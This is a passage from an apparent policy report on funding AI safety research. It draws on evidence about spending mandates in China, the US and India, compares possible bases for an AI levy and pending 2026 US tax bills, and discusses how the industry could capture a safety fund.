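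China rewards R&D spending with a lower tax rate instead of requiring it. Since 2008, a company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise has paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a large company must spend at least 3% of its sales on R&D, a medium-sized one 4% and a small one 6%. Applicants must also pass an audit and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates. The lower rate applies to the whole profit, so a company with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million could save about 3 million in tax by spending 0.3 million more to raise its R&D from 2.9% to 3% of sales.

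Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required US health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small groups on medical claims, and at least 85% of premiums from large groups. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers.

Brazil's rule looks most like a minimum for research spending. IEA's *PROPDI* says electric utilities must spend 1% of their net operating revenue on R&D, except those that generate power solely from renewables or cogeneration (producing electricity and useful heat together). There is little good evidence of the rule's effect on total research. The government later widened it to include innovations closer to market and added ways to measure impact. A safety spending minimum could also shift towards work that companies can sell.

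### Spending rose

India's voluntary code of 2009 seems to have had little effect. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) studied the spending duty that replaced it. They followed nearly 4,000 companies from 2012 to 2015 and compared the change in CSR spending at companies the law covered with the change at companies it did not. The share of covered companies that spent anything rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Average spending rose by about 6 million rupees per company, or 9% of the 2014 average among companies already reporting CSR.

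Those figures are uncertain because most companies did not have to disclose their CSR spending before 2015. Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so a company that had funded a school for years without disclosing it could look like a new donor. They still found an increase of 9.7 million rupees when they used only the companies and years with reported figures.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the tax records of about 300,000 Chinese manufacturers a year to count how many companies reported each level of R&D relative to sales. Without the tax cut, the number of companies should decline smoothly as that level rises. Instead, large companies clustered at 3%, medium-sized ones at 4% and small ones at 6%, and no group clustered at another group's threshold for the tax cut.

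A change in the tax law makes it hard to attribute this pattern to anything else. Until 2008, foreign-owned companies already paid low taxes and had little to gain from qualifying, and the large ones showed no clear crowding at the 5% threshold then in force. Once the government abolished their tax privileges, they began to crowd at the new 3% threshold.

The economists estimated the size of the response by fitting a smooth curve to the companies well away from each threshold and using it to predict what companies near the threshold would have reported without the tax cut. In 2011, large companies near the threshold reported 25% more R&D on average than predicted, medium-sized ones 17% more and small ones 10% more. Part of the increase was relabelling, but real R&D also rose, by an estimated 16.4% at the median company that increased its reported R&D to qualify.

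*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had historically spent less than the required minimum share of premiums on medical claims with insurers that already met it. In the individual market, claims rose by 7% at the insurers that had been below the minimum. The estimate for group insurance was 2%, but it was imprecise. Claims rose most at the insurers that had been furthest below the minimum.

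### Some companies cut back to the minimum

The most worrying finding for a minimum on safety spending comes from India's largest companies. The stock market regulator had made the top 100 disclose their corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending a year before the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna could therefore compare that year with the next for the 55 companies that had complete figures and no losses.

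| CSR spending in 2014 | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 | Total, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1bn rupees | 22.6bn rupees |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4bn rupees | 13.0bn rupees |
| All | 55 | 1.15% | 1.6% | 30.6bn rupees | 35.6bn rupees |

Total spending rose by 16%, but cuts at ten generous companies offset 40% of the increase at the other 45. The share each company spent varied widely in 2014, but in 2015 many were at or near 2%.

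Ten companies are a very small sample, and there were no large companies outside the law to compare them with. Unusually high spending often falls the next year for unrelated reasons, and unusually low spending often rises. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at companies whose spending began between 1% and 2%. These companies were already at or above the typical level, so a drift back to the average should have lowered their spending. It rose by about 0.4 percentage points instead, which suggests that they were moving towards the legal figure.

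The two economists suggest several explanations. Companies may use CSR to show they are better than their competitors. A company that gave 4% of its profit when others gave nothing stood out, but once everyone gives 2%, it might have to give 8% to stand out as much, and it may decide this costs too much. Companies may also come to see the percentage in the law as the normal amount to give, or being required to give may reduce their desire to give voluntarily.

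All of these could apply to AI developers, particularly one that attracts customers and staff by being known for safety. Suppose two developers each use $9 billion of research compute a year, and one devotes 3% of it to safety while the other devotes 12%. Together they spend $1.35 billion on safety. If a law sets a floor of 6% and both developers spend exactly that, the total falls to $1.08 billion.

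A legislature could avoid this by setting the floor above what any developer now spends. The proposed floor of 25% of all compute is probably high enough, but a more cautious initial floor might not be. A floor of 5% of research compute, for example, would be below the 6% that Anthropic reported for July 2026. The law could also forbid companies from reducing their share, but developers would then have a good reason not to increase it, because they could never reverse the increase.

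Indian companies seem to have cut other spending as well. The share of covered companies that advertised fell relative to companies the law did not cover, perhaps because charity and advertising both buy goodwill. An AI developer might likewise take money from security or product testing if those did not count towards its required minimum.

### Old costs under a new name

Chinese accounting rules place R&D within administrative expenses, alongside travel, office equipment and managers' salaries. A company can therefore reach the threshold by reporting other administrative costs as R&D. If companies do this, their remaining administrative costs should drop suddenly at the threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that drop in all three size groups. At large companies it was 0.8% of sales, roughly a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

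A company might really have moved money from administration to research, or begun to count research it had previously overlooked, so this doesn't prove relabelling. The companies that choose to qualify also differ from those that don't, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the policy. The economists therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax saving against the cost of extra research and the risk of punishment for misreporting. They chose the model's settings to match the crowding, the drop in other costs and the companies' productivity.

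In the model, relabelled costs make up 24.2% of the R&D that companies report in order to qualify. The share ranges from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Assuming that a quarter of the drop in administrative costs was genuine barely changed the other main estimates.

The 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, so relabelling makes up a much larger share of the increase. For example, a company with sales of 1 billion yuan that reports exactly 3% reports 30 million yuan of R&D. At the average rate, 7.3 million of that is relabelled and 22.7 million is real. If its real R&D has risen by 16.4%, the median increase, it used to spend 19.5 million. Its reported R&D has then risen by 10.5 million yuan but its real R&D by only 3.2 million, so relabelling accounts for about 70% of the increase. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

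China's tax authorities keep invoices from both sides of each sale, which makes it difficult to invent an expense. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found no sign that companies understated their sales to make R&D look like a larger share. The weak point was classification, because an invoice doesn't show whether an expense was really for R&D. A safety floor would have the same weakness, because chip records don't show the purpose of an experiment.

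Even if developers relabelled spending at the Chinese rate, a high safety floor could greatly increase real safety spending. If the hypothetical developer had to report $4 billion of safety spending and relabelled 24.2% of it, about $3 billion would be genuine, five times the $0.6 billion it spends under the strict definition of safety work. But the Chinese rate may not apply to such a large increase, or to a field whose boundary is so unclear.

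### When spending is the goal

The American rule was meant to lower premiums by limiting the share insurers kept for administration and profit. Cicala and colleagues found that premiums hardly changed. Insurers met the requirement mostly by paying more in claims.

An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims owes its customers a $1 refund. If it negotiates lower hospital prices and cuts claims to $75, it owes $5. It pays for the negotiators and keeps none of the savings. If it instead lets claims rise to $80, it owes no refund and is no worse off than when claims were $79, and it may please hospitals or patients.

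Relabelling can't explain the result, because insurers appeared to cut their administrative spending by far too little to match the rise in claims. The higher claims were not necessarily wasteful. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase probably lowered what patients paid out of pocket. If the rest went to hospitals as higher prices, patients gained nothing from it. Cicala and colleagues did not try to judge whether society was better or worse off overall.

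A spending floor for safety would create a similar problem. Suppose AI agents let the invented developer do its $4 billion of safety research for $2 billion. It would still have to spend the other $2 billion on safety. That might pay for useful new projects, but the developer could also comply by overpaying contractors or running larger experiments than it needs. Oversized experiments would also help it meet a compute floor, though overpaying contractors would not.

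### Paying for a shortfall

In India, a company that neither spends the money nor gives an acceptable explanation faces a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or less than $6,000 over a year. Its responsible officers face fines too. Of 53 large companies whose reports Dharmapala and Khanna examined, about a third spent 2% or more, and nearly all the others gave explanations, many unconvincing. Some complained that the rule was new or that they had too little time to find good causes, and others promised to make up the difference later.

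The American refund works much better as a deterrent because it grows with the shortfall. Insurers refunded over $1 billion for 2011. In the market for individuals, the share of customers whose insurers were below the minimum fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013.

Many states had set their own minimums before the federal law, without much success. In states that required insurers in the individual market to spend at least 75% of premiums on claims, plans that missed the target provided over 40% of coverage in 2010. State officials often used insurers' forecasts to approve premiums and did not enforce the minimum when actual spending turned out lower.

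The invented developer is $3.4 billion short of its spending floor under the strict definition, so a fine on the Indian model would be too small to matter. A rule on the American model would require it to pay out the full $3.4 billion, perhaps to outside safety researchers, so it could not save money by missing the target. The regulator would have to check what the developer had spent, because it could write a plan to spend more next year and not follow it.

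A serious duty also costs companies more than the amount they must spend. India's government first proposed a strict 2% requirement and added the "explain" option later. When news of the strict version broke in August 2010, companies just above the profit limit lost 2.6–3.3% of their stock-market value relative to those just below it, according to Dharmapala and Khanna. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, put the average loss at 4.1%. Permanently giving up 2% of profits should reduce a company's value by only about 2%. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute part of their estimated loss, roughly 1% of value, to the cost of committees, paperwork and managers' time. Such overheads would matter less to an AI developer with billions of dollars to spend on safety, because the cost of running a committee doesn't grow in proportion to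 the budget.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Crowding at the spending threshold is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. It appeared under a tax reward, a refund rule and a duty with almost no penalty, so it doesn't seem to depend on one country's institutions. Relabelling should also occur wherever it is unclear which spending counts, as it is for safety research. The evidence that companies treat a required minimum as a maximum is weaker because it comes from so few companies.

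The AI proposals would require a much larger change than these laws produced. Claims at low-spending American insurers rose by 7%, and real R&D at the median qualifying Chinese company rose by 16%, whereas the invented developer would have to increase its safety work almost sevenfold. None of these studies shows how companies respond when a law demands so much at once. In the model of Chinese companies, a little relabelling carries little risk and the risk grows with the amount, so a developer could not meet a distant target by relabelling alone. But that depends on auditors recognising exaggeration, which would be difficult if safety work were vaguely defined.

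Chinese companies could also decline to take part. In 2011, about half of the large companies that could have been expected to raise their R&D to the threshold did not. Those that did were 13.5% more productive than the rest and could expand their research more easily. Companies with few good projects relabelled more of their costs as R&D. A legal floor would bind every developer, including any with few useful safety projects, so relabelling could be more common than it was in China.

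Chen, Liu and colleagues simulated a tax credit open to every company and found that, where relabelling is common, a threshold can produce more real research for the same public money. Officials can then concentrate their audits on the companies that claim to have reached the threshold. Enforcement should be easier for frontier AI developers, because there are so few that a regulator could examine each one closely.

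But it would be much harder to learn whether the floor worked. With thousands of companies, economists can compare those just above a size limit with those just below it. A law covering five developers wouldn't allow that comparison, and one unusual company could dominate the average. Chen, Liu and colleagues could also measure what the research achieved. They estimated that doubling real R&D raised a company's productivity by 9%. Safety research has no equivalent measure, so even if officials confirmed that safety compute had tripled, they might not know whether the models were less dangerous.

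To tell whether a law raised safety spending, evaluators would at least need to know how much developers spent before it. In India, reliable figures for the year before the spending law existed only for the largest companies, because a separate rule had already made them report. A legislature considering a safety floor could require developers to disclose their safety spending and compute, under a common definition, for a year or two before the minimum takes effect. Developers might spend less during that time to make a later increase look larger, but auditors could check earlier records for signs of a sudden drop.

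## What would a levy be charged on, and how much would it raise?

A safety levy needs a base that a tax office can count, such as chips, training runs, data, tokens or revenue. A low rate can raise a lot of money. Press reports from August and September 2026, based on unnamed sources, put the combined annualised sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion. If sales continued at that pace for a year, a 1% levy on those sales would raise about $1.35 billion, or 16 times the $84 million a year proposed for CAISI, the US Department of Commerce's AI body. The base is harder to choose than the rate, because each possible base discourages different behaviour and can be avoided in different ways.

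*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. The purposes given in its summary include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power, but not funding safety research.

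### Chips and data centres

Jones suggested taxing GPUs to fund safety research. The tax would fall first on whoever buys the chips, mainly cloud companies and developers with their own data centres. Officials could charge it when a chip is made or sold, or every year that a company owns one. A one-off charge on sales would spare every chip bought before the law took effect, so companies would rush to stockpile, while an annual charge would remove that incentive. Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, points out that a GPU tax would also create a system for tracking the hardware.

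The law would have to define which chips the levy covers. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) asks whether the tax would apply to a GPU rendering a video game or a phone correcting spelling. He expects that companies would relabel their computing to escape any narrow definition, and that a broad one would cover everything with a processor.

Senator Bernie Sanders's draft bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or server racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each. Phones and gaming computers fall far below these power thresholds. The bill treats connected sites under the same control as one, so a company could not avoid coverage by dividing a large data centre into small adjacent ones.

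A levy could also be charged on electricity. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. According to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data centre drawing 1 gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, and its operator would owe about $88 million, slightly more than the sum proposed for CAISI. But the tax per calculation would halve whenever chips became twice as efficient. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) also warn in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that utilities do not monitor the power that some data centres generate on site.

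Companies could avoid any of these charges by building abroad. Albrecht expects an American compute tax to push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who defends a temporary compute tax, concedes the risk but replies that data centres take years to move and that some need to be close to their users. Companies would therefore find it harder to avoid a tax on chips that serve customers than a tax on chips used for training, since training can take place far from any customer.

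### Training runs

In an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Mowshowitz responds to a proposal to tax each request that software sends to a language model. He would rather tax large training runs, where he thinks the greatest danger lies. Training a model is expensive but each request costs very little, so a tax per request would mostly discourage cheap, useful requests. Customers would also pack more work into each request and choose the most powerful model available, to make the tax worth paying.

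He wants the tax on training to rise faster than the size of the run. Suppose the tax grows with the square of the cost, so that ten times the compute means a hundred times the tax:

| Cost of the training run | Tax | Tax as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.1m | 1% |
| $100m | $10m | 10% |
| $1bn | $1bn | 100% |

A small developer would pay very little under this tax, while a frontier developer would pay as much in tax as it spent on the training run. But the frontier developer could cut its tax to $100 million by training the same model in ten stages of $100 million each and paying $10 million on each stage. The law would therefore have to treat all the training that went into one model as a single run.

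A tax on final training runs would also miss most spending on research compute. Based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024, a flat 1% tax would have raised $5 million if charged on final runs and $50 million if charged on all research compute. Taxing only final runs would give developers a reason to shift work into experiments, which are harder to count.

A levy on training runs should be easier to enforce than a tax on use, because there are few very large runs. Mowshowitz adds that, as a last resort, officials could check whether the developer of any model in use had paid.

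### Training data

A tax on data can come close to a tax on training compute. A proposal drafted for a hackathon on slowing down AI development multiplies the amount of data by the size of the model:

Tax = Φ(P, D₂) − Φ(P, D₁), where Φ(P, D) = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

- **P** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- **D₁** and **D₂** are the bytes of data the model has learned from before and after the taxed training, taken as running totals.
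- **γ** (gamma) is a price that depends on the type of data.
- **cap** is an allowance that exempts small models.

The proposal sets γ so that a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion. At the same rate and with no allowance, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters, trained on 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its parameters times the amount of training text, so the levy would fall mostly on large general-purpose models. Because of the subtraction, a developer who trains a model in stages would owe the same total as one who trains it all at once.

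However, developers could easily reduce the number of bytes they are charged for. A developer that filtered the 45 terabytes down to the best single terabyte would owe about $22 million instead of $1 billion, and filtering often makes a model better. It could also train repeatedly on the same text, which uses more compute but adds no new data. Companies that had already trained large models would owe nothing on them, which would give them an advantage over newcomers.

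The proposal would let governments spend the proceeds on social programmes or AI safety research. Few other AI tax proposals mention safety research.

### Tokens

A token tax applies when a company sells use of a model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a percentage of the customer's token bill. They would collect it in the country where the customer is, which would give revenue to countries that have no AI developers. They would exempt smaller AI companies and sales to other businesses.

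The exemption for businesses could remove most of the tax base. If 70% of the hypothetical developer's $20 billion in revenue came from other businesses, a 1% token tax would raise $60 million instead of $200 million.

Developers decide what counts as a token. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that companies may change how they count. This matters less under the definition by Irwin and colleagues, because a percentage of a customer's bill stays the same however the company divides the text. It matters more if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if customers pay a flat subscription and officials have to estimate the value of what they used.

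Irwin and colleagues propose three levels of audit to catch false reports:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares its own logs with the developer's reported token count.
2. If that fails, officials charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generated its output.

A developer could evade a token tax by counting the same text as fewer tokens, by passing off one model as another, or by hiding the tokens a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues accept that the technical problems at the first two levels are unsolved, so a token tax today would need full inspections. Some developers also own the data centres that run their models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but it would then be checking itself.

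A business can avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own chips, because nobody sells it tokens. To find such users, Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring hardware and studying an international register of GPUs. The token tax would then need much of the same tracking as a chip tax.

They consider a tax on calculations one of the most serious alternatives to a token tax and admit that it may be easier to audit. Their main argument against it is that efficiency gains would shrink the revenue. If a developer halves the calculations needed to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations raises half as much, whereas they say a token tax would raise the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token. But they propose a percentage tax, which would raise the same amount only if the developer kept its price unchanged, and competition would probably force the price down.

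A bigger flaw for safety is that a token tax charges developers for serving customers but not for internal research, including research by AI agents. A small token tax probably wouldn't shift much compute, but any shift would be toward internal research, whereas the AI Futures Project's proposed floors would push developers the other way.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest base to check, because companies already report it to investors and tax offices. A levy on revenue would also raise money from a company's first sale, whether or not the company makes a profit. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

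A levy on AI revenue alone would be hard to apply because someone has to decide which revenue comes from AI. All the revenue of a developer that sells only AI would count, but a company such as Google can add AI to a search engine or an office package without charging for it separately. The levy would therefore give companies a reason to bundle AI with other products.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that using both measures would stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining the token. The invented developer would owe $600 million, which is 3% of its $20 billion revenue. It would owe more under the token measure only if its tokens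 were worth more than $30 billion, which might happen if it gave many of them away.

| Base | Who pays first | What the levy discourages | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Cloud companies, and developers that own data centres | All computing, including safety experiments | Building abroad |
| Training runs | Developers | Very large runs | Splitting runs, or moving work into experiments |
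| Training data | Developers | Large models trained on a lot of data | Filtering or reusing data |
| Tokens | Developers, who may raise prices | Serving customers | Running free models in-house |
| Revenue | Developers | Selling AI services | Bundling AI with other products |

### The objection to taxing compute

Many economists dislike compute taxes because compute is an input, something businesses use to make other things. *The future of tax policy* (2026) compares taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek and Lockwood, who wrote the paper, accept taxes on AI services that people buy for their own use, but want to exempt AI used in manufacturing or research. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

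Albrecht gives the theory behind this view, a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should tax final consumption, not production. Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of compute or $105 of labour. It would choose compute, but a 10% tax raises the cost of compute to $110, so the company switches to labour. The job now uses $5 more of society's resources, and the government collects no tax on it.

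That reasoning assumes that compute harms nobody else. If the $100 of compute also imposed $10 of expected harm on other people, its full cost would be $110 and the switch to labour would save society $5, which is the case for a corrective tax.

Albrecht accepts the principle but doubts that it supports a tax on compute. Compute may also benefit people who don't pay for it, such as when chipmakers learn to make cheaper chips or AI leads to inventions in other industries. If those benefits exceed the harms, the right policy is a subsidy. He distrusts arguments for either policy, because anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. That is a reasonable objection to setting a precise rate, but no reason to think the correct rate is zero.

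The objection that compute is a poor measure of danger is harder to answer. A fuel tax tracks the damage from carbon because a thousand cars emit about a thousand times as much as one, but AI risk doesn't add up this way. The first company to train a model with dangerous new abilities may add much more risk than the tenth to train a similar model, even though both use similar amounts of compute. The same chips can also do harmless work, such as weather forecasting. A charge on training runs near the frontier would fit the danger better than a charge on every chip, but a government considering such a charge might prefer to require permission for each run.

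A levy meant only to fund research doesn't have to match the harm, and its rate can be low. The waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate, as Albrecht himself notes. Economists approximate it as:

Waste = ½ × ε × t² × B

Here t is the tax rate, B is annual spending on the taxed item, and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which that spending falls when the price rises by 1%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026. If B is that amount and ε is 1, a 1% levy would raise over $7 billion and waste about $37 million, or half a cent per dollar raised. A 10% tax would waste more than 5 cents per dollar. The waste would be greater if companies could easily build elsewhere, but the steel comparison is much weaker at a 1% rate.

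American tax law already favours computing. According to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A 1% levy on the four investors would raise about a tenth of that.

### Steady revenue or less of the activity

A corrective tax succeeds when companies do less of what it taxes, but a fund paid for by the tax then receives less. Imagine that companies spend $100 billion a year on compute, and that each percentage point of tax cuts this by $1 billion:

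| Tax rate | Spending on compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99bn | $0.99bn |
| 10% | $90bn | $9bn |
| 50% | $50bn | $25bn |
| 90% | $10bn | $9bn |

A 90% levy nearly closes the industry yet raises $9 billion, the same as a 10% levy that barely slows it. Above 50%, each increase slows companies further but raises less for safety research. A legislature has to decide whether it cares more about slowing companies or funding research, and a rate low enough to provide dependable funding will probably do little to slow them.

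In The American Prospect, Casar called for a tax that would both slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. His bill eases the conflict between these aims by raising the rates when unemployment rises, so more money comes in when more people need work. Nobody publishes a comparable monthly figure for AI risk that could be used to adjust a levy for a safety fund.

Revenue from a levy can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. If investment in data centres collapsed, a levy on new chips would raise very little, while existing models would be as dangerous as before. Research teams need funding for several years at a time, so a levy on chips would need a reserve. A levy on revenue from AI services might fall less in a downturn, but a developer that kept its best model for internal use would pay nothing on that model.

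### What 1% would raise

The latest revenue figures for the two largest independent developers are uncertain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In August, Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion at the end of July. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so a fast-growing company may never have earned that much in twelve months. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which is $32.6 billion when doubled to cover a full year, or about half its reported run rate.

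| Base | Amount a year | 1% levy | Compared with $84m for CAISI | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first-half revenue, doubled | $32.6bn | $0.33bn | 4 times | Reported revenue, extrapolated |
| Anthropic's run rate, July 2026 | Over $65bn | $0.65bn | 8 times | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's run rate, September 2026 | About $70bn | $0.70bn | 8 times | Unnamed sources |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740bn | $7.2–7.4bn | 86–88 times | Company plans |

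These amounts should not be added together, because a levy on both would tax some compute twice. The cloud companies build data centres partly to rent compute to developers, who pay for it out of their revenue. The capital spending also includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Funding CAISI alone would take a levy of about 0.06% on the two developers' run rates, or just over 0.01% on the four companies' capital spending. The government could easily cover that from its general budget, so the case for a special levy depends on wanting to fund something larger or to make the industry pay. Raising the $100 billion a year in Jones's slides would take a levy of about 14% on the four companies' capital spending, and more if they cut back in response.

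Albrecht quotes Korinek's judgment that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant impact, but they were discussing whether it could support people who lose their jobs. Safety research costs far less than that. A 1% levy on Anthropic's run rate would raise about as much as the company's safety compute seems to cost in a year.

### Where the 2026 tax bills send the money

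The AI taxes before Congress would mostly help workers or the general public. Under Casar's bill, introduced on 6 August 2026, all the proceeds would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as building houses and caring for children or the elderly, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for job training, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

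Sanders's bill would take shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. The bill covers companies with over $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at around $7 trillion and could pay every American about $1,000 in the first year.

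Those payments would total about $350 billion, more than the 1% of GDP that Jones thinks the country could justify spending on AI risk. The bill reserves the money for direct payments and for a decent standard of living, including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. It doesn't explain where the cash would come from. The payments can't require the fund to sell its shares, and developers that make no profit are unlikely to pay dividends. The commission that votes the shares would have to promote "public safety", among other goals, so the bill might affect how carefully companies develop AI without funding any research.

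| Proposal | What it taxes | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | The higher of token value or AI revenue | Jobs programmes and training |
| Sanders | Half of each company's shares | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing and the environment |
| Wyden (draft) | Gross receipts of data centre operators | Mainly people harmed by AI's effects on the economy |
| Salinas | Electricity used by data centres | Public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste clean-up and infrastructure |
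| Warren | AI companies, partly by their data centres' energy use | Workers |

None of these sponsors lists AI safety research among the intended uses. Casar's bill comes closest, since Leddy reports that its jobs programmes include scientific research. A university might win a grant to hire safety researchers, but it would compete with housing, schools and hospitals, and the bill's measure of success is jobs created. Senator Ron Wyden, the most open to suggestions, asked for comments on how to use the revenue from his tax, though he wants to give priority to people hurt by AI's economic effects.

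## Who would control a safety fund, and how could the industry influence it?

None of the AI taxes before Congress reserves money for safety research, so nobody has had to decide who would spend it. Whoever runs a safety fund would choose which problems count as safety, which researchers to pay and what they may publish. AI companies would have good reasons to influence those decisions, and so would the government collecting the money. Three existing schemes give some idea of the pressures: Britain's levy on gambling companies, the American fund for nuclear waste, and the fees drug companies pay towards the review of their products.

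### Possible recipients

A government institute, such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, could test rival companies' models side by side. Its staff could use secret intelligence, about biological weapons for example, and report worrying results directly to ministers. A developer's own safety team mostly knows one company's models, and its managers can keep a bad result inside the company.

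A research council is a public body that awards grants to scientists, usually after other scientists have reviewed their proposals. It could train new researchers and fund work that no company would want to fund, such as a study likely to show that a profitable training method can't be made safe. An independent foundation could do the same with less political interference if it had its own trustees and a large enough reserve to outlast a hostile government. It could also fund critics of both the industry and the state.

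An international fund could support research that rival countries trust. Chinese and American officials have little reason to accept the assurances that companies in the other country give about their own models.

### The funds proposed in Venice

IDAIS's Oxford statement had asked developers to spend a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. In September 2024, its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". The participants, who met for three days in Venice, included Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

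The funds would pay for basic safety research and for ways to verify a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. A government could then check a company's test results or confirm that the company had installed the safeguards it promised. Countries might later use similar methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs.

The participants did not propose a levy. They wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI R&D, but did not give a percentage or say how to raise the money. For the hypothetical developer, a twentieth of R&D would be $0.6 billion and a third would be $4 billion, and either might count as significant. In their summary, the participants wanted governments and philanthropists to provide the money so that the research would be independent, but in the detailed section they added corporations to those who should "enable"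 it. They set no rules about who would sit on a board or award grants, so a company could contribute and ask for a board seat.

Governments' joint efforts have been small so far. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the launch came with just over $11 million for research into AI-generated content. A 1% levy on the hypothetical developer's revenue would raise 18 times that amount every year.

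### How companies could capture a fund

Capture could begin before the fund awards its first grant. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the fund's staff would ask them which problems are most urgent. These experts might honestly name the problems they meet at work, such as models that ignore instructions. The fund would then invite proposals on those problems, and good researchers would apply. Every grant could be sound, yet none would fund research on whether companies should stop a risky kind of training altogether.

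Company representatives on the board would have more direct power. They could vote on the budget for each topic, or object to an applicant who had criticised their employer.

Keeping developers off the fund's board would not prevent them from influencing research if researchers still needed their help. Assume again that a safety researcher costs $1 million a year and uses $3 million of compute. If the fund pays the researcher and a developer donates the compute, the developer supplies three-quarters of the project's resources. The developer could also refuse access to its best model, delay access for months, or insist on approving the paper before publication. Researchers who expect to need the same model next year have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

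Grantees also need jobs when their grants end, and AI companies can pay much more than universities. A researcher who hopes to join a company may avoid projects that would annoy it. The officials who award the grants may also hope to work for these companies.

Finally, companies could threaten the fund's income. OpenAI and Anthropic would each pay roughly half of a levy on their combined sales. If either company persuaded the legislature to exempt its sales, the fund would lose about half its budget, so its managers would have reason to keep both companies content. A levy on revenue would also give the fund a financial interest in the industry's growth, creating a conflict if its researchers concluded that the industry should grow more slowly.

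### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, British gambling companies had to contribute to research, harm prevention or treatment, but the regulator could not set the amount. The charity GambleAware distributed much of the money. It received about £47 million in 2022–23, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024).

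In January 2023, The Guardian reported that the gambling industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, wanted four large companies to choose which projects received a quarter of the money donated to GambleAware. SBC News' *BGC hits back at misleading reports on RET influence* (2023) reported that the council denied this and said its members had "no say" over funding.

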